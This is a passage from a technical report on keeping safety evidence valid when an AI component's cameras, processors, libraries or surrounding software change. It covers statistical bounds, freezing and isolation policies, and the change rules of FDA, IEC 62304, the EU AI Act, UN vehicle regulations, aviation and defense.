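Engineers can connect old and new evidence by recording the same scenes with both the old and new sensors. Any obstacle that the new system misses is one that the old system either missed too or caught, so the new miss rate is at most the old miss rate plus the rate of obstacles that only the new system misses.

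The factory classifier missed 18 of 12,000 images, so its miss rate with the old camera is below 0.237% with 97.5% confidence. If the engineers then record about 5,900 obstacle scenes with both cameras and the new camera causes no new misses, the rate of new misses is below 0.063%, also with 97.5% confidence. The two bounds add up to 0.3%, which meets the requirement with 95% confidence overall. If the new camera caused one new miss, the engineers would need about 8,900 scenes.

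Comparing the cameras on paired scenes takes fewer recordings than the 10,000-image test if the cameras behave almost identically, but it offers little benefit if they don't. It also depends on the old test images and the new paired scenes representing the same conditions. If the factory has installed brighter lighting since the first test, the engineers can't add the two rates.

### Freezing, isolating or re-verifying on a schedule

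A company could avoid calculating an allowance or collecting new data by freezing the hardware and software, because the safety result stays valid if nothing changes. Freezing is reasonable for a short trial, such as the Grampian mammography study, or for a machine with no network connection and a short service life.

Keeping software frozen is much harder for a connected product. Security researchers report tens of thousands of new software flaws every year, but attackers exploit only a small share of them. A company can therefore postpone many patches, but it needs a way to install the urgent ones quickly.

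Frozen hardware still fails after its manufacturer stops making it. If a company has 1,000 vehicles and 3% of the processors fail each year, it needs about 300 spares for ten years and has to buy them before production ends. It will still have to switch to a different processor if it underestimates the failure rate or extends the vehicles' life.

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable use |
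|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | No routine re-verification | Security flaws accumulate and spare parts run out | Short trials, disconnected machines |
| Isolating | Most patches stay outside the verified part | The boundary needs its own checks | Vehicles and medical devices with network connections |
| Scheduled re-verification | The whole system stays current | Every cycle costs time and test data | Servers and products with frequent updates |

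Isolation means keeping the network and its input code on a separate computer, or at least in a separate process, from the parts that communicate with the outside world. Engineers can then patch the communication software without changing the libraries that perform the network's arithmetic. A separate process also prevents an unrelated library from altering how the network handles very small numbers, as gevent did.

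The best place for the boundary is where engineers can compare outputs bit for bit. An image decoder, for example, needs security patches because it reads files that an attacker may have prepared. If the decoder runs outside the isolated part, engineers can patch it and repeat the stored-file comparison, which takes minutes and would expose most accidental changes.

With scheduled re-verification, a company collects non-urgent updates and verifies them together, perhaps every three months. This reduces the number of test campaigns and tests the combined effect of the changes, which can be larger than their separate effects suggest. But if the combined build fails, engineers have to remove updates one at a time to find the cause.

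For most connected products, combining isolation with a regular update schedule is the best choice. Freezing is then a temporary measure between updates. The company should test a replacement processor while it can still buy the old one.

Engineers may have to install an urgent patch before they have time for a full test. Picardi and colleagues point out that operating restrictions can sometimes preserve a safety case without changing the model. The factory could install the patch, rerun the reference inputs, and limit the vehicles to walking speed or to areas without people until the engineers finish the remaining tests. The restriction has to address the possible failure. A lower speed helps if the classifier might recognize an obstacle late, but not if it might miss the obstacle altogether.

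## Meeting the legal and certification rules on changes

Engineers who have decided what to verify again may still need permission to release the change. Some rules let the manufacturer judge a change and record its reasoning, while others require an authority to approve it before release.

### Software changes to medical devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a 510(k), a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Federal regulations require a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The manufacturer first decides whether a change meets these criteria. If it decides not to submit a new 510(k), it documents its reasons and keeps the record for FDA inspectors.

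FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is the current guidance for this decision. It isn't binding, but the regulation behind it is. The manufacturer works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, documenting it is usually enough.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared? Again, documenting it is usually enough.
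3. Does it create a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the change probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).

FDA also discusses changes of compiler, driver, library, operating system and hardware platform. None of these automatically requires a submission. The manufacturer has to consider how extensive the change is and how it affects the device.

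The manufacturer can use the comparisons described in earlier sections to answer these questions. If every stored test file decodes to bit-identical output after a security patch to an image decoder, that is good evidence for a yes to the first question. If some pixels change, the manufacturer has to continue to the other questions. Converting a classifier to 8-bit integers can change several percent of its decisions, so it falls under the fourth question.

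The FDA requires a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, even if routine tests go well. If tests give unexpected results, the manufacturer has to reconsider any earlier decision not to submit one.

The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the device in its last cleared 510(k), so a series of small updates counts as one large change once their combined effect is significant. It must also assess simultaneous changes separately and together. Assessing them together would help catch the kind of combined loss that *SysNoise* measured.

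A 510(k) doesn't normally list details such as the version of a printer driver, but FDA expects manufacturers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software and firmware their devices contain. The manufacturer's assumption record therefore has to be more detailed than its 510(k).

The highest-risk devices need premarket approval instead of a 510(k). Changes to them generally require a supplement to that approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Manufacturers use a companion document, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), for hardware and other non-software changes to 510(k) devices. Both 2017 documents cite quality-system rules that FDA has since replaced with rules based on the international standard ISO 13485.

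### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer can ask FDA to authorize future changes together with the device. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the tests each one must pass, and the benefits and risks. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). In an FDA presentation with the same title, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) explain that plans are optional and that the FDA division reviewing the device decides which changes a plan may cover.

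Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces the previous edition, from December 2024. According to The FDA Group, a consulting firm, the 2025 update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 edition lists several changes that a plan may cover:

- new makes, models or versions of an imaging system
- different compatible hardware
- updated operating systems
- updated cloud infrastructure

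The manufacturer must test each change against acceptance criteria set in advance. It compares the modified device with the original and the most recent version. If the device fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that change. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

The tolerances in an assumption record work well as acceptance criteria. For example, a plan could allow a new inference library if no score on the reference inputs changes by more than the rounding allowance and the component makes the same decisions on the test set. FDA wants a small number of specific changes, so it is unlikely to accept a plan that covers "any future processor".

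FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finalize it in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Other countries are also adopting predetermined change control plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on these plans for all medical software, and that Australia has a draft of its own.

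### Third-party software under IEC 62304

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It uses the term SOUP, "software of unknown provenance", for components that the manufacturer didn't develop for the device, such as PyTorch, a graphics driver or an image decoder.

For every SOUP component, the manufacturer records the name, supplier and exact version. If a software failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also state what the component has to do and which hardware and software it needs, and review the supplier's published list of known bugs. Before installing an update, the manufacturer assesses its effect on safety and approves the change. It then repeats any verification the change affects. The manufacturer makes these decisions itself, though auditors can examine the records.

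A list of known bugs can omit numerical changes that were intentional, such as PyTorch's TF32 default and gevent's fast-math settings. A manufacturer should therefore rerun the reference inputs after each update, as well as reviewing the known bugs.

### When another company upgrades the scanner

In the Scottish mammography case, the X-ray machines received new software while the AI system stayed the same. In the United States, the rule on new submissions for devices cleared through a 510(k) applies to changes that a manufacturer makes to its own device. On a plain reading, a scanner upgrade like this one would not by itself require the maker of a cleared AI product to submit anything, and the maker might not hear about the upgrade.

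The closest example in the 2017 guidance is a patient monitor that uses another company's blood-oxygen sensor. The sensor's maker releases a new version, and the monitor's maker has to adjust its software to recognize the new version number. FDA concludes that documenting the adjustment is enough. But in this example, the new sensor collects and processes data to the same specifications as the old one. In Scotland, the upgrade changed the images, and the AI accepted them without adjustment.

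Once the AI's maker learns of the problem, it does have to investigate complaints, and it must report the malfunction to FDA if it could contribute to a death or serious injury. Its fix may also need clearance. In Scotland, the vendor's solution was to raise the decision threshold, which changes the AI's sensitivity and specificity. In a similar example from FDA, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) because its change to an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms affects sensitivity and specificity.

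The maker could argue that the new threshold only restores the performance FDA cleared, which would fall under the second question. But FDA's examples for that question involve software that failed to meet its specification. Here the software worked as specified and the inputs changed. The guidance doesn't settle this case, so the maker should ask FDA before relying on that argument.

A change control plan would avoid the dispute. The plan could cover new software versions on named scanners and specify how many cases the manufacturer must test before setting a new threshold. Innolitics' transcript shows that FDA also considers plans with different settings for different hospitals, as long as the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. The plan works only if the manufacturer learns about the upgrade, so the manufacturer's contracts should require hospitals to report upgrades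 in advance.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI systems used in safety functions. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to the trade association Leaseurope, on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The rules below therefore don't apply yet, and providers have time to prepare. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

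Annex IV of the Act lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain. For the deployment environment, it requires:

- the versions of relevant software and firmware, and any requirements for updating them
- a description of the hardware on which the system is meant to run
- where applicable, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software
- the relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's life

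Annex IV doesn't specifically mention the number format, batch size or compiler settings, so documentation that satisfies an inspector may still be too vague to serve as an assumption record.

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change after the system reaches the market is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe expected hardware and software changes in its first assessment, much as it would in an FDA change control plan.

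The provider first judges whether a change is substantial, and public authorities can challenge that judgment later. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the provider can test the changed system against that figure. If accuracy on a new processor falls below the stated level, the provider can hardly claim that the change doesn't affect compliance.

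Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital could take on these duties by moving an AI product to an unsupported computer. It is less clear whether upgrading a separate scanner counts as a change to the AI system. Either way, the provider must monitor the system's performance after sale, which should reveal a jump like the one in Scotland.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A major hardware replacement could therefore bring an exempt system under the Act.

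### Road vehicles

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs later software updates. The manufacturer needs a system for managing updates. The authority audits this system and issues a certificate that is valid for up to three years.

For each update, the manufacturer has to record the hardware and software versions, confirm that the update suits the vehicles receiving it, and assess whether it affects any approved system, such as emergency braking. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update and keep the record. If it affects the approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require new tests.

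The regulation also introduces an identification number for the software relevant to an approval. The manufacturer has to change this number only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore contain different builds of the same network, so the number can't replace the file hashes in the assumption record.

The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can release an update without asking a regulator first, but they must recall vehicles with safety defects.

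ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It describes how to build a safety argument for an AI component and maintain it during operation. The specification is voluntary, so no authority has to approve a change under it, but a manufacturer can use the argument as evidence when seeking approval.

The newest UN text covers automated driving systems in general. It was scheduled for a vote in June 2026, and such regulations normally enter into force at least six months after adoption, so it could not apply before about January 2027. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring of vehicles in use. Authorities would therefore also examine the manufacturer's own process for assessing changes.

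### Aviation

Aviation guidance separates the trained model from its implementation more clearly than the other rules do. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its machine-learning concept paper in March 2024. The paper distinguishes the *trained model*, which comes out of training, from the *inference model*, which runs on the aircraft.

EASA expects the developer to identify every conversion or optimization after training and to show that none has damaged the model's required properties. The developer must also assess the differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model, then retest the inference model's performance and robustness. If only the processor changes, the developer repeats the implementation work, but the evidence about the training data can remain valid. A new camera also affects the evidence about the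 data, because the training and test data must represent the new camera's output.

The concept paper is guidance and has no legal force. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment.

ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard by the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, makes a similar separation. Developers write an exact description of the trained model, and software or hardware engineers implement that description under existing aviation standards. The standard was still in preparation when Valot and colleagues wrote about it in 2025. After publication, aviation authorities must still accept it before a company can rely on it for certification.

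The existing software standard, DO-178C, covers two of the changes discussed in this report. If a new compiler or compiler setting produces different machine code, test results from the old code may no longer be valid. If the processor changes, the developer has to repeat the tests of how the software and hardware work together. EASA and the FAA accept this standard, so these expectations already apply.

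Under EU rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. An approved design organization can approve minor changes internally, while EASA approves most major changes.

### Defense

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires new verification and testing after any change to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that has passed its initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must repeat earlier software tests to find anything the change has broken, and automate this regression testing where feasible.

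This test must identify any new operating states (modes such as searching or tracking) and any changes in how the system moves between them. New or altered states need further testing. This works well for conventional control software, but a target-recognition network on a new processor can have the same states and still classify some images differently. Testers should therefore include the network's decisions on stored images in the regression test.

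The department and its military services make these decisions without an outside regulator. If a change makes the algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment substantially different from those of the approved weapon, senior officials may have to review the weapon again.

### A new camera with the same resolution

Suppose a manufacturer replaces a camera with another model of the same resolution, and the network accepts the new images without code changes. The table compares the consequences for three products: skin-lesion software in the United States, a stand-alone system in the EU that detects stopped cars in a road tunnel and closes the lane (assuming it counts as high-risk), and a car's emergency braking system under the UN rules.

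| | Skin-lesion software | Tunnel system | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Manufacturer | Provider | Manufacturer |
| No new approval or assessment | An authorized plan covers the camera, and it passes the planned tests | The provider planned for the change, or compliance is unaffected | The new camera doesn't affect the approved braking system |
| Otherwise | New 510(k) likely | New conformity assessment, usually by the provider itself | Authority extends the approval or requires tests |
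| Rules apply | Now | From 2 December 2027 | Now |

The skin-lesion product is based on an example in the 2024 edition of FDA's guidance. In that example, a manufacturer had validated its software with one camera, and its plan for future changes allowed smartphones and tablets whose cameras met minimum specifications. Two new smartphones met those specifications and performed as well as the original camera, so the manufacturer needed no new submission. A thermal camera was outside the plan and did require a submission. These plans cover changes that would otherwise generally need a submission, so a manufacturer without one will probably have to file a new 510(k) even for an ordinary camera.

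If the provider replaces the tunnel system's camera, the provider assesses the change. If the tunnel operator fits a different camera model on its own initiative and accuracy falls below the stated level, the operator may legally become the provider and have to carry out the assessment.

The carmaker has the least freedom. Emergency braking has its own UN approval, and a new camera can affect how well the system detects pedestrians, so the carmaker would normally have to notify the authority of the change under the braking regulation. Regulation 156 also applies if the camera needs a new software driver or a retrained network.

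A new camera isn't exempt in any of these cases just because its resolution matches the old one's, since its images can still differ in ways that affect the safety result. All three companies therefore need labeled recordings from the new camera to know which row of the table applies. The tunnel provider may never have to show its results to an authority before release, but it needs as much test data as a carmaker with the same accuracy requirement.
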